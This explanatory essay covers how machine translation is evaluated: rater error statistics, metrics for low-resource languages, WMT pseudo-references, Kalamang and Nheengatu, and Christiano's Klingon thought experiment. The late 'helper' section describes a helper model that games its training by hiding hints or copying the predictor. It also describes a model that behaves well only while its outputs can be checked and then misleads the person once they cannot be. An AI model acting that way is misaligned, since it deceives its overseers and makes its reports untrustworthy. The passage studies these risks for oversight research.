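Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have overtaken human translation in accuracy while still lagging in fluency. Two of the seven systems were more accurate than one human translation, and all seven were less fluent than it. Those systems date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better on both.

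Marking more errors doesn't necessarily make someone a better rater, because some of the marks may be objections to good wording. Popov and colleagues compared which stretches of text each group had marked. The professionals marked 90% of what WMT's raters had marked, while WMT's raters marked only 21% of what the professionals had. But the 90% overstates the agreement, because a segment counted as 100% if WMT's raters had marked nothing in it, and they marked so little that there must have been many such segments.

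The two slower groups agreed less than their similar totals suggest. The professionals did not mark 35% of what the in-house evaluators marked, and the evaluators did not mark 48% of what the professionals marked. Each group must have either overlooked real errors or marked some that weren't there.

Popov and colleagues concede that nobody can measure the quality of the ratings objectively, but a single mark is easier to check. In an example from their guidelines, an English sentence describes three wires, one of which carries the "sign of the input", but the Russian translation uses the word for "signal". This sounds plausible in a sentence about electronics, and a hurried rater could easily accept it. Once someone points it out, anyone who reads both languages can see that a sign, such as plus or minus, is not a signal.

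The study can't fully separate the effects of skill, time and protocol, because only the professionals used RATE. But the protocol can't be the whole explanation, because the in-house evaluators used the same protocol as WMT's raters, with some extra examples in their instructions, and marked five times as many errors.

### Metrics that predict raters better than raters do

Popov and colleagues also compared the professionals' marks with those of two automatic methods. XCOMET-XXL, a learned metric, covered 33% of the professionals' marks, and GEMBA-MQM, which uses the language model GPT-4o to mark errors, covered 44%. Both covered more than WMT's raters (21%) but less than the in-house evaluators (52%).

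Researchers usually judge a translation metric by how well its scores agree with human ratings. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) tested human raters the same way, comparing each one's ratings with those of other people. The best metrics often ranked level with the raters or higher. Proietti and colleagues give several reasons for caution about calling this human parity.

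One way for a metric to win such a contest is to be a better judge. Suppose that each rater's score is the real quality of the translation plus an independent random error of about the same size for every rater. If the scores of two raters have a correlation of r, then

correlation between one rater and the real quality = √r

At WMT25, the average correlation between English–Russian raters was 0.36. If all their disagreement were random, a perfect judge would have a correlation of 0.60 with each of them, which is higher than their correlation with one another but still looks mediocre.

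A metric can also outscore a human rater by making the same mistakes as the other raters. If only one rater in ten knows that the Spanish word *constipado* means "having a cold", a metric that accepts the translation "I am constipated" agrees with the other nine, and the rater who knows the word gets the lowest agreement score.

Agreement with raters can't distinguish these two cases. It does show that a metric can replace an average rater in predicting what other raters will say, which is useful to a developer who needs only that. It can't show that the metric evaluates translations more accurately than the raters do. Proietti and colleagues ask whether researchers can still reliably measure improvements in metrics. The question is fair, because a metric that avoided a mistake most raters make would score lower for it.

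### How raters' mistakes hide a difference

Even if the raters are right more often than not, their mistakes can make a real difference between systems very hard to find. Let e be the share of a system's segments that contain an error, s the share of those errors that raters catch, and f the share of good segments that they wrongly flag. The share of segments that they flag is then

observed error rate = s·e + f·(1 − e)

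Suppose that one system has errors in 2% of its segments and a better one in 1%. Raters catch 60% of the errors and wrongly flag 10% of the good segments. The observed rates are

0.6 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.110 for the worse system

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.105 for the better one

One system makes twice as many errors as the other, but the raters' figures are 11.0% and 10.5%, and nearly all of the flags are false. The number of segments needed from each system to establish a difference between two observed rates, p₁ and p₂, is roughly

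n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 reflects the common statistical standard of a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of finding one of the expected size. The formula assumes that each system translates different segments. The table applies it to several kinds of raters.

| Raters | Observed rate, worse system | Observed rate, better system | Segments from each system |
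|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| Catch 90%, wrongly flag 2% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 6,500 |
| Catch 60%, wrongly flag 10% | 11.0% | 10.5% | 60,000 |
| Catch 60%, wrongly flag 10%, majority of three | 4.0% | 3.4% | 14,700 |
| Catch 60%, wrongly flag 10% for the worse system and 12% for the better | 11.0% | 12.5% | No number is enough |

With raters who catch 60% of errors and wrongly flag 10% of correct segments, the test needs about 26 times as many segments as with perfect raters. Their mistakes halve the measured gap between the systems, which quadruples the number of segments needed. The false flags also add random variation, which multiplies that number by another 6.5. WMT25 collected between 326 and 450 ratings per system in the language pairs that used ESA. Those ratings were graded scores for whole paragraphs, so this calculation doesn't apply to them directly, but a campaign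 of that size probably can't distinguish two systems that both make very few errors.

More ratings solve this problem as long as raters make the same kinds of mistakes with both systems. But if raters wrongly flag 12% of the better system's good segments and only 10% of the worse one's, the better system has the higher observed error rate, and collecting more segments only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. The order reverses once raters wrongly flag slightly more than 10.5% of the better system's good segments. Taking the majority of three raters doesn't help in this example either, since the observed error rates become 4.6% for the better system and 4.0% for the worse one.

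A better system may depart from the source's wording more often, and raters who compare the texts word by word may mistake a good idiom for a mistranslation. The system may also use the correct technical term where raters expect a familiar but wrong one.

At the median speeds in Popov and colleagues' study, judging 60,000 segments from each system at the pace of WMT's raters would take about 1,140 hours. Judging 6,500 from each at the professionals' pace would take about 1,370 hours, even if the professionals caught 90% of errors and wrongly flagged only 2% of good segments. If raters' mistakes were purely random, a developer might as well hire fast raters and collect more ratings. The better reason to pay for slow raters is that they may be less likely to mark a translation down because it is good.

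A developer can plant errors in translations to estimate how many errors raters catch. Earlier WMT campaigns did this, and Kim and colleagues had to remove the planted errors from the data before counting the real ones. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than those a strong system makes. Estimating how often raters wrongly flag good segments is harder still, because someone first has to establish which segments are good.

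### What each definition implies

The example began by assuming true error rates of 2% and 1%. Whether there are such rates depends on what makes a translation correct.

Suppose a translation is correct because the actual raters accept it. Then the observed rates of 11.0% and 10.5% are the real ones, and when the order reverses, the second system really is worse. It would be meaningless to say that a system is better than its raters can tell, because there would be nothing for them to miss. Popov and colleagues would not have shown that WMT's raters overlooked anything. They would only have added a second standard, by which the same translations contain about seven times as many errors.

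The claim is meaningful if correctness depends on what ideal raters would accept. It then means that people with more skill, time and context would prefer the system's translation, and the 13 professionals reasonably approximate such people. The definition is harder to apply when a system is better than every living translator, because nobody can consult the raters it refers to.

With an independent criterion, the claim is that the better system misrepresents the source in 1% of its segments, whether or not anyone notices. This explains how raters can be wrong, but it doesn't give the developer a way to find out that they are.

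The production definition runs into trouble earlier, at the writing threshold, because it excludes an English joke that no skilled translator would have thought of. A defender could say that skilled translators would have thought of it with unlimited time, but the best evidence for that is that they recognize the joke as good when they see it, which is approval rather than production.

A defender of the human definitions can also reply that all this is hypothetical, because better raters, more time or better tools have so far revealed the differences that raters missed. In 2018, professional translators who read whole documents saw a gap that the original raters had not. The professionals in Popov and colleagues' study distinguished systems that WMT's raters couldn't. Verification rules widened the human translations' lead over Gemini, although people had picked the examples to make models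 fail.

This is a good record, and it doesn't simply reflect a preference for human work. The professionals in 2018 rated the human translations higher, while those in the Russian study found two systems more accurate than the human translation. But the record includes only differences that somebody eventually noticed. If a system used the right term and every available expert thought it was wrong, they would record it as a machine error.

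In the reply, raters' judgments serve as evidence, since a difference that better raters found must have existed when earlier raters missed it. The reply also depends on the developer being able to find better raters and recognize them by something other than their verdicts. Catching the mistake about the wires may require a rater who knows some electronics as well as both languages. For English and Russian, Popov and colleagues found 13 suitable professionals and paid them twice the hourly wage of the in-house evaluators.

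## Languages with few qualified raters

Popov and colleagues needed 13 professionals to recheck ratings for English and Russian, two of the world's largest languages. For most of the other 7,000 or so languages, a developer might not find three qualified raters. In *Omnilingual MT*, which describes a Meta system covering more than 1,600 languages, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the shortage to migration. Older speakers of a small language usually know it well, along with an official language of their country. Younger people who have moved to cities are fluent in the official language and often in English, but less so in their grandparents' language. So the people who could compare an English source with its translation are often not the ones who know the target language best.

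One remedy is to start from a language other than English. Many speakers of K'iche', a Mayan language of Guatemala, know Spanish much better than English, so a developer who starts from Spanish has more people to choose from. Translators also need context, since the English "you" can mean one person or several. Alastruey and colleagues therefore gave their translators whole paragraphs, with notes on the people involved and the tone.

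Having few translators weakens the production definition because it takes several to reveal a mistake. If one of ten translators renders "Estoy constipado" ("I have a cold") as "I am constipated", that translation looks odd beside the others, but if it is the only translation, it becomes the reference.

The approval definition needs raters who can check one another. If a language has only two available raters, there may be no third to settle a disagreement, and when the two agree, they may both have learned the same wrong word from the same dictionary. A strict definition of "skilled" can exclude everyone, while a loose one lets in people who don't know the language well.

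Under an independent criterion, a shortage of qualified raters doesn't change which translations are correct, but a developer who wants to check a K'iche' translation still has to ask someone who knows how K'iche' speakers talk.

### Ratings for 119 of 1,600 languages

Meta's earlier project, No Language Left Behind, produced NLLB-200, the model that Attia and Fikri later trained on round trips. It also produced FLORES-200, which contains test sentences with human translations in about 200 languages and is the standard benchmark for translation on this scale. Few test sets since have covered more than 300 languages.

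For the new system, Alastruey and colleagues had people rate translations from 1 to 5. The team looked for language pairs that the same people are likely to speak, such as Indonesian and Batak Angkola, or Hausa and Central Kanuri. Only 43 of the 161 translation directions involve English. Under the rating protocol, raters consider register and the surrounding paragraph as well as meaning. In a trial on 14 directions, agreement between raters averaged 0.80 under this protocol and 0.57 under the previous one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For French–Swahili, agreement was 0.84 under the new protocol and 0.36 under the old one.

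These ratings cover 119 languages and varieties, about 7% of the 1,600. The comparison between the finished system and its strongest rival covers 80 of these languages and varieties, in 57 translation directions. The finished system averaged 3.38 and the rival 2.67. The gap was widest in translation from well-resourced into less-resourced languages, at 2.99 to 1.61.

However, the averages leave out some of the hardest directions and cover only those in which at least one system worked to some extent. When more than 80% of the first batch of ratings for a direction were the lowest possible score, the team concluded that neither system was producing anything meaningful and cancelled the remaining ratings, which was a sensible way to save raters' time.

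Alastruey and colleagues used the Bible to estimate translation quality for 1,560 languages. The systems translated a test portion into English, and the researchers scored the results against an English reference using MetricX, a learned metric. They then converted each score into a predicted human rating, using a curve fitted to real ratings. By this estimate, one version of the new system conveys the core meaning of most sentences from 440 languages, compared with 221 for NLLB-200.

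The estimate assumes that the curve also holds for scripture and for hundreds of languages in which nobody has rated any translations. The new system had also trained on other parts of the Bible, and Alastruey and colleagues accept the risk that test material was in the training data. A model that identifies a verse may be able to reproduce a familiar English version without being able to translate the source.

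Translation into small languages is even harder to assess. Automatic scores suggest that the system's output is better than random text in about 1,200 languages. Alastruey and colleagues say that none of their metrics can adequately measure whether the output is grammatical or natural, so they don't know how many of these languages the system translates into well enough.

### Metrics trained on other languages

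Learned metrics are trained to predict human ratings, and most of those ratings are for well-resourced languages. Alastruey and colleagues used their new ratings to test how well existing metrics work for other languages. The table gives the rank correlations between human ratings and the best version of each metric. "Large" languages have at least 50 million known sentence pairs, and the rest are "small".

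| Metric | Large to large | Small to large | Large to small | Small to small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF++ (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| COMETKIWI | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| xCOMET | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| MetricX | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| BLASER 3 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

xCOMET is much better than plain overlap for translation between large languages but no better between small ones, where COMETKIWI is worse than overlap. BLASER 3, the team's own metric, leads or ties in every column, but it was trained partly on ratings in many of the same translation directions.

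A low correlation doesn't always mean that a metric is bad. French to Zarma, a language of Niger, and English to Plains Cree, an Indigenous language of Canada, were among the worst directions because they had very few good translations for a metric to pick out. English to Egyptian Arabic did badly because many translations, as at WMT25, were in Modern Standard Arabic, which raters penalized and the metrics did not.

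The metrics also failed to detect translations into the wrong language. Alastruey and colleagues therefore multiplied each score by a language-identification program's confidence that the output was in the right language. This raised the average correlation for reference-free xCOMET from 0.32 to 0.39 and improved every other reference-free metric.

### Fluent Russian instead of Kazakh

At WMT26, ten language pairs had no human reference of any kind. *In the Blind* built pseudo-references for these and six other pairs by choosing among machine translations. Seven models translated 3,277 documents using up to five prompts, which gave up to 26 candidates per document. Two quality-estimation metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi, each ranked the candidates, and the one with the best average rank became the pseudo-reference. A third metric, xCOMET, was used only to mark likely errors in the candidates.

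The team then ran a simple program, py3langid, that guesses what language a text is in. It flagged 154 of the 3,277 winners.

| Translation into | Documents | Flagged | Language the program reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 198 | 63 | Ukrainian (50), Russian (13) |
| Kazakh | 198 | 54 | Russian (51), others (3) |
| Armenian | 198 | 14 | Russian (13), another (1) |
| Indonesian | 198 | 9 | Malay, by mistake |
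| All other targets | 2,485 | 14 | Various |

The program wrongly flagged nine Indonesian documents because it confuses Indonesian with Malay. That leaves 145 documents in the wrong language, most of them transcripts of speech. Their target languages all have a neighbouring language with far more text for models to learn from. Similarity between languages can't fully explain the errors, because Kazakh is not related to Russian and Armenian has its own alphabet.

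One of the Kazakh documents is a telephone conversation from an old film. The instructions named Kazakh twice, but the model EuroLLM produced fluent Russian. The Russian scored better on all three metrics than the Kazakh translation from Gemini that the team eventually chose, so giving the metrics different weights would not have changed that ranking.

Comparing the top candidates with one another only reduced the number of flagged documents to 87. If several models mistakenly answer in Russian, their agreement counts in favour of the Russian version. Having GPT-5.5 correct the winners worked better, leaving 19 flags, 18 of them Indonesian. But GPT-5.5 also rewrote more than 98% of the documents, although fewer than 5% had the problem it was meant to fix.

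The team got rid of the remaining flags by changing how candidates were selected. The new score uses MetricX and subtracts a penalty for the wrong language:

score = (x − μ) / σ − 3p

Here x is the candidate's MetricX score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of these scores for all candidates for the document. p is the program's confidence, from 0 to 1, if it reports the wrong language, and 0 otherwise. For the film dialogue, μ was −8.42 and σ was 8.21.

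| | Russian candidate | Kazakh candidate |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.65 | 2.58 |
| (x − μ) / σ | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Penalty, 3p | 3.00 | 0 |
| Final score | −2.18 | 0.71 |

Without the penalty, this method would have selected 162 flagged documents. It selected 18 with a penalty of 0.5p and none with 3p. The full penalty worsened the average MetricX score by only 0.05 points on a 25-point scale. Having no flagged documents doesn't guarantee that there were no errors, because the program that imposed the penalty also counted the flags. It also penalized correct Indonesian translations that it mistook for Malay.

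Whether a text is in Kazakh doesn't depend on raters' opinions, and the program that checks it wasn't trained on ratings. The program doesn't test meaning, but it caught output in Russian that three metrics trained to predict human ratings had missed. Anyone who reads Kazakh would have rejected that output immediately, so the metrics had failed even to predict raters' judgments.

### What the raters found afterwards

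WMT26's raters later scored the pseudo-references under ESA and found a problem that the language check couldn't detect. The table groups the rated segments by the kind of model that supplied the selected translation. The last column compares the pseudo-references with six of the strongest participating systems on the same segments.

| Selected translation came from | Segments | Average rating | Difference from the six systems |
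|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,912 | 81.4 | 2.1 points behind to 0.9 ahead |
| One of five open models | 2,541 | 65.2 | 14.4 to 17.3 points behind |

The problem in the second row was the selection. MetricX had given TranslateGemma the best average score of the seven models, but raters gave the documents selected from it an average of only 54.1, compared with 80.9 for those selected from Gemini. The documents in the second row were not noticeably harder, since Gemini's own entry scored 82.8 on the first group and 82.5 on the second.

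Overall, the pseudo-references came 13th of 44 systems when every segment counted equally and 20th when every document counted equally. Human translations written from scratch came first under both weightings, although the automatic judge had ranked them low.

Kazakh and Armenian were among the pseudo-references' best languages, at 3.1 and 1.2 points behind the six systems. The language penalty had moved most selections in both languages to GPT-5.5 and Gemini, which wrote in the right language more often and also translated better. Belarusian was 9.0 points behind despite the same shift. Nobody rated the selections made without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty improved the ratings.

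The pseudo-references were more successful as a standard for ranking other systems. On segments that also had a human translation from scratch, ranking 30 systems by their chrF scores against the pseudo-references gave a rank correlation of 0.83 with the raters' order, compared with 0.82 for scores against the human translations. This comparison could not be made for the ten language pairs without human references, which were the reason for building the pseudo-references. GPT-5.5, which wrote 23% of the pseudo-references, had the highest overlap with them, although raters placed it eighth.

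### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

WMT26 found people to rate Kazakh translations, but researchers working on Kalamang, a language with virtually no presence on the web, had no raters. Tanzer and colleagues used Kalamang to test whether a language model can learn to translate from one grammar book. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on how models handle long texts, lists the materials as the book, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of sentences.

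For comparison, a person who was not fluent in Kalamang did the same task. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) calls this human baseline somewhat flawed, because the person could keep learning from the test examples. The test also had only 50 short, easy examples in each direction. When Google later tested its Gemini model, the same person rated both Gemini's translations and their own. The human ratings therefore came from someone who was still learning the language and had an interest in the result.

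Aycock and colleagues tested which part of the book the model was learning from. They separated the example sentences and word pairs, which come with English translations, from the grammar explanations. They gave different parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations of 100 test examples with chrF++.

| Material given to the model | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
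| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |

For translation into English, the examples did slightly better than the whole book with less than a fifth of the text. For translation into Kalamang, they provided about 85% of the book's gain. Aycock and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap by putting the examples into a regular format with glosses, which label each part of a sentence and show, for instance, that *bal* means "dog". This raised the score to 33.7.

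The model did better with the explanations alone than with no material. The gain may have come mostly from vocabulary, since the scores closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the material. In similar experiments with Nepali and Guarani, the examples also did as well as or better than the whole book in nearly every case.

Aycock and colleagues conclude that, for translation, collecting translated sentences is more useful than describing the grammar. Bilingual people therefore still have to supply those sentences, even when a grammar book exists. The researchers couldn't engage proficient speakers, so the scores measure only overlap with reference translations. A rise from 11.0 to 34.4 is clear progress, but it doesn't show whether a Kalamang speaker would understand the translations.

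### Who sets the standard

Even when speakers are available, they may disagree about what counts as correct writing. In *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026) built a translation system between Portuguese and Nheengatu, an Amazonian language with an estimated 6,000 to 10,000 speakers. They found at least four spelling traditions in their written sources: those of academics, a missionary translation of the New Testament, schools on the Rio Negro, and a project to translate a smartphone's menus.

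About 14% of the different Nheengatu words in their training data have more than one spelling, even ignoring accents, and these words make up 70% of the running text. Accents can also vary within a single document. Brazil's Constitution in Nheengatu has *istadu-ita* ("states") 63 times and *istadu-itá* 23 times. If the reference has one and the system writes the other, a whole-word metric scores the word 0, while chrF scores it 0.86. A rater from one spelling tradition might also mark another tradition's spelling as an error, as some WMT25 raters did with Serbian in the Latin alphabet.

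Carraro and colleagues didn't rely on learned metrics, because nobody has validated them for Nheengatu. They also don't claim that any particular chrF++ score means the system is usable. They cite an earlier study by Pinhanez and colleagues, in which automatic scores for Nheengatu translators differed substantially from speakers' judgments of how useful the translators were. In their own experiments, forcing the system to use the right legal terms made repetitive, runaway output three to five times as common, but chrF++ barely changed.

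Adding transcribed conversation to the training data raised scores on speech by 24 to 27 points but left scores on written text almost unchanged, so a benchmark made only of written text would not have shown the improvement.

If a developer doesn't ask speakers which standard to follow, the standard comes from the training data. For most languages, the only large digital text is scripture, so a system will tend to adopt the spelling and style of Bible translators. Outsiders also help decide what counts as a language. Alastruey and colleagues count languages by international codes, and acknowledge that these don't always match how speakers see their own languages. Aycock and colleagues rely on the Kalamang community's continued consent to research on its language, but that consent doesn't give speakers a say in which translations count as correct.

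Carraro and colleagues think the Nheengatu community should choose how to spell its language. A Nheengatu Language Academy has existed since 2021, but they don't treat any institution or tradition as the sole authority. They kept the original spelling of every sentence and recorded which spelling tradition it used, so that a later system can follow whatever speakers decide. They had also tried making the spelling uniform, but that didn't improve the translations.

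For spelling, the constitutive view seems right. If Nheengatu speakers settle on *istadu-itá*, their agreement makes that spelling correct, and there is no further fact they could have missed. The same applies to new legal terms. Fifteen Indigenous translators spent two years on the translation of the Constitution that Brazil's Supreme Court and National Council of Justice published in 2023. If readers adopt the translators' word for a legal concept, it becomes the right word. A rater can still be mistaken about which word readers have adopted.

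Nheengatu speakers can decide what to call an amendment, but not what the Portuguese text contains, so a translation that omits an amendment is incomplete even if they approve it. When Carraro and colleagues matched the two editions article by article, they found that the Nheengatu book had wrongly numbered items and lacked a whole block of amendments. They also excluded six pairs of passages from their test sets because of errors in content.

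## Translation when nobody knows both languages

The Kalamang experiments relied on people who knew both Kalamang and English to supply the translated examples in the grammar book. In 2020 Paul Christiano, a researcher then at OpenAI who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, imagined a case without such people. In his example, there is plenty of text in both English and Klingon, an alien language from *Star Trek*, but none of the Klingon text comes with a translation and nobody speaks both languages.

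A developer trains a language model on both collections until it is fluent in each. To predict Klingon text well, the model has to learn a lot about what the words mean, so it should be able to express the meaning of a Klingon sentence in English. But training has rewarded it only for continuing Klingon with Klingon and English with English. Nobody can show it a correct translation or reward it for producing one.

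One reader suggested a prompt saying that English-speaking researchers had analysed a Klingon phrase "and concluded it roughly means", which the model would then complete. Christiano replied that this would at best predict what human researchers would conclude. If the researchers would get the phrase wrong, a good predictor would get it wrong too, even if it had the information to do better.

Something similar happens with real languages. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on ordinary web text with models trained on the same text without the 2% of documents that contain more than one language. Removing those documents cut BLEU translation scores by 56% but hardly affected how well the models answered questions across languages. Adding back only the parallel texts, 14% of the bilingual documents, restored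 translation to 91% of its original level. So a model can understand two languages fairly well and still translate badly between them. The scores don't show whether the weaker models had the knowledge to translate correctly and failed to use it.

### Why feedback and debate don't easily help

Raters who don't know Klingon can compare two English explanations of a Klingon sentence only as pieces of English. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) gives three supposed translations of a text in Santali, a language of India: one about the Sarna religion, one about a railway line in Patna, and one about children and wild animals. All three are readable English, and a reader who doesn't know Santali can't tell which of them is a real translation.

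Another option is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Ideally the debaters break their disagreement into smaller questions until they reach one that the person can answer. In Christiano's example, one model claims that the Klingon word "qapla" means "great success" and the other claims that it means "minor success".

No single passage is likely to settle this. Suppose that each passage containing the word is 1.05 times as likely to occur if "great success" is right as if it is wrong. One passage is very weak evidence, but a hundred independent ones favour "great success" by about 130 to 1, since 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131. The person would have to weigh all hundred. To interpret each one, the debaters would also have to agree on the other words in it, which may be just as hard as agreeing on "qapla". They may also be unable to cite the passages,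 just as someone who speaks Spanish and English can translate a word without remembering where they learned it.

A reader proposed that each debater write a complete dictionary. The judge would then pick a random Klingon passage and decide which dictionary helps more in understanding it. Christiano answered that this would take a great deal of work to repeat many times, and that much of what people know about a language doesn't fit in a dictionary, so a person with only a Spanish–English dictionary is a mediocre translator. The judge would also need a test of which dictionary is more helpful, and the best test Christiano could think of was whether the dictionary helps a person predict the next word.

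Christiano found methods that learn to translate without parallel text, such as Lample and colleagues', impressive but insufficient. They output a translation but can't explain that a phrase is an idiom, or that a word names a small animal that may be something like a frog. He saw no reason to think they use everything a model has learned about a language. He also wanted a method that would work beyond translation, wherever a model has learned something its users don't know.

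### A helper that explains Klingon

His own tentative proposal uses the Klingon text as the test:

1. While the main model trains, the developer also trains a helper, a model that explains Klingon phrases in English.
2. Software picks a passage of Klingon and hides the next word.
3. A person who doesn't know Klingon uses the helper to work out what the passage is about, then predicts the hidden word.
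4. Training adjusts the helper so that the person's predictions improve.
5. Finally, a person uses the same helper to judge proposed English translations, and these judgments train a translator by reinforcement learning.

Steps 2 to 4 don't require anyone who knows both languages, because the right answer is whatever the Klingon author wrote. They also use the weak evidence that is awkward to handle in a debate. If the correct definition of "qapla" makes each passage 1.05 times as probable, it improves the score by only log 1.05, or about 0.05, per passage. But training adds up these gains over the whole collection, so nobody has to weigh the passages one by one.

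*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version of the general method, which it calls "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". For Klingon, the aim is to find the helper z that maximizes

log prior(z) + Σ log P(next word | passage, z)

P is the probability the person assigns to the correct next word after consulting the helper. The prior measures how believable the helper's explanations are before anyone tests them.

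The prior matters because a helper can improve predictions with false explanations. One reader's example was a list of fruit in which the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple". The probabilities in the table are invented.

| What the helper tells the person | Is it true? | Probability given to the right word | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage is a list of fruit | Yes | 0.05 | −3.00 |
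| The passage is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza | No | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| The next word is probably the following one, which it gives in Klingon | Yes, but it explains nothing | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The honest explanation gets the worst score. The helper can cheat like this without access to the hidden word, since a model that predicts Klingon well can guess it. Christiano raised this danger himself, writing that without a good prior the helper could end up as just another copy of the Klingon model.

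Another reader replied that wrong meanings would usually lead the person to wrong predictions. If the helper says that "qapla" means "failure", the person will expect mourning where the text goes on to describe a feast. That reader wasn't sure whether such mistakes would be corrected often enough.

Christiano suggested that a crude prior might be good enough for translation, and conceded that he had been a little too pessimistic about this case. The prior would require the helper to stick mostly to explaining what terms mean, but would not favour one meaning over another. It would penalize both bad explanations in the table, because neither is about the meaning of a term. The helper could still hide a hint in a definition, for example by explaining the previous word as "a fruit that people list before pineapples". But if it had to define that word the same way everywhere, the hint would make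 predictions worse in other passages.

This still assumes that someone can put the prior into practice. The helper is a large neural network, and Christiano knew of no credible way to state which complex programs are more believable than others. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes his view that neural networks have the wrong prior built in, because training favors solutions that are simple for the network. It adds that a model might predict well only as long as it expects bad predictions to be penalized. Such a helper could explain Klingon correctly while the hidden words can be used to test it, then mislead the person in step 5, where there is nothing to test it against.

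### Whales, turtles and the mermaid

The discussion also produced an idea that leaves the person out. The developer would translate an English text into Klingon piece by piece, and train the translator to make each piece unsurprising to the Klingon model, given the pieces before it. Two years later, a theory built on a related idea asked when plausibility by itself can identify the right translator. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, had sperm whales in mind, whose calls nobody can translate. The theory makes four main assumptions:

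- A correct translation is what a "mermaid" fluent in both whale and English would produce. Where English has no words for something, she may write "(something about echolocation)".
- Texts with different meanings for the mermaid get different translations, so no two whale texts become the same English text.
- The learner chooses from a known set of translators, and the set includes the mermaid's.
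- The learner has a prior ρ, which gives the probability of any English text as a translation from whale. It can be a language model with a prompt about whales. It never gives one of the mermaid's translations a probability of zero.

In this theory, the mermaid's translations only have to be among the plausible English texts, and whales may never express most of those texts. The theory does not assume that whale grammar is like English grammar or that whales talk about the same things as people. Methods that match word patterns across two languages need the two collections of text to be roughly alike, but people write about things, such as smartphones, that whales don't discuss.

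The learner picks the translator f that makes its translations of all the whale texts x₁, …, xₘ most plausible together, by minimizing

Σ log (1 / ρ(f(xᵢ)))

Suppose a whale says it has been to the reef, and a bad translator writes "ocean basin". Both versions of the opening read equally well, and GPT-3 gave them about the same probability, 10⁻¹⁸. When the next paragraph mentioned a lot of sea turtles at the reef, the correct version had a total probability of 10⁻²², while the version that switched from "ocean basin" to "reef" had 10⁻²⁶. A translator that writes "basin" both times avoids the contradiction, but the probability is still only about 10⁻²⁵, presumably because turtles don't live deep in ocean basins. It could also mistranslate "turtles", but then it would have to keep changing other words to match. Goldwasser and colleagues expect such a "web of deceit" to fail eventually.

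They illustrate the same logic with a puzzle. The English sentences are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small, shrimp-like animals). The Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". In each language, only one animal eats its own kind, so *siarc* is the shark. The shark also eats *eog*, which must be salmon, and salmon eat *bennog*, which must be herring.

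Without the sentence about sharks eating sharks, the remaining Welsh describes a chain in which *siarc* eats *eog* and *eog* eats *bennog*. Sharks, salmon and herring fit this chain, but so do salmon, herring and mysidacea. The extra sentence rules out the wrong translation, even though that translation is good English.

### What the bounds promise

Goldwasser and colleagues turn the puzzle into a mathematical model with n things in English, r of them in the other language, and random facts linking pairs of things. The average thing has d links, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two languages agree on the facts. With at least 99% probability, the share of mistranslated sentences after seeing m of them is at most of the order of

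log n / (α²d) + (1/α) · √(r log n / m)

More text reduces only the second part. The first part shrinks when the languages agree more or when each thing has more links. A language that expresses many connected facts is therefore easier to decipher than a simple one, which is the theory's main claim.

The guarantee is weak for small languages. With the constants from the full theorem, it takes about 46,000 things to guarantee an error rate below 10%, even with perfect agreement, unlimited text and the most favourable density of links (about a third of all possible links). The experiments used artificial languages with nine or ten things, for which the theorem gives no guarantee, but the results still supported the claim that richer languages can be translated more accurately.

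A second model drops the links and relies on nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", which neither whales nor people would say. Let α now be the share of texts that are nonsense, and suppose that a translator gets a share e of whale texts wrong. If each mistake has a chance α of producing nonsense, the translator gets through m texts without doing so with a probability of about

(1 − αe)ᵐ ≈ exp(−αem)

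If the learner is choosing among N translators, fewer than one this bad should survive once

e > ln N / (αm)

For example, there are 1,000! possible dictionaries that pair a thousand words with a thousand others, and ln(1,000!) is about 5,900. If 1% of texts are nonsense, the learner needs roughly 5.9 million texts to get the error rate below 10%. That is only 100 times as many as the same kind of calculation gives when every text comes with its correct translation. The full theorem has the same form, with extra constants, and more data stops helping once m exceeds the number of different texts in the whale language.

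However, the number of possible translators, N, must be limited. If a translator may pair whole sentences in any way, as in the permutations that pass every round trip, N is so large that the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

The models also assume that facts or nonsense are distributed at random, whereas real languages contain near symmetries. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues note that swapping "left" and "right" hardly ever makes a text implausible. They call this a plausible ambiguity, and their general theorem guarantees only that the learner's error will be no greater than that of the worst such ambiguity. They suggest that the swap adds little error if the two words count as similar in meaning, but it would still make translated directions wrong.

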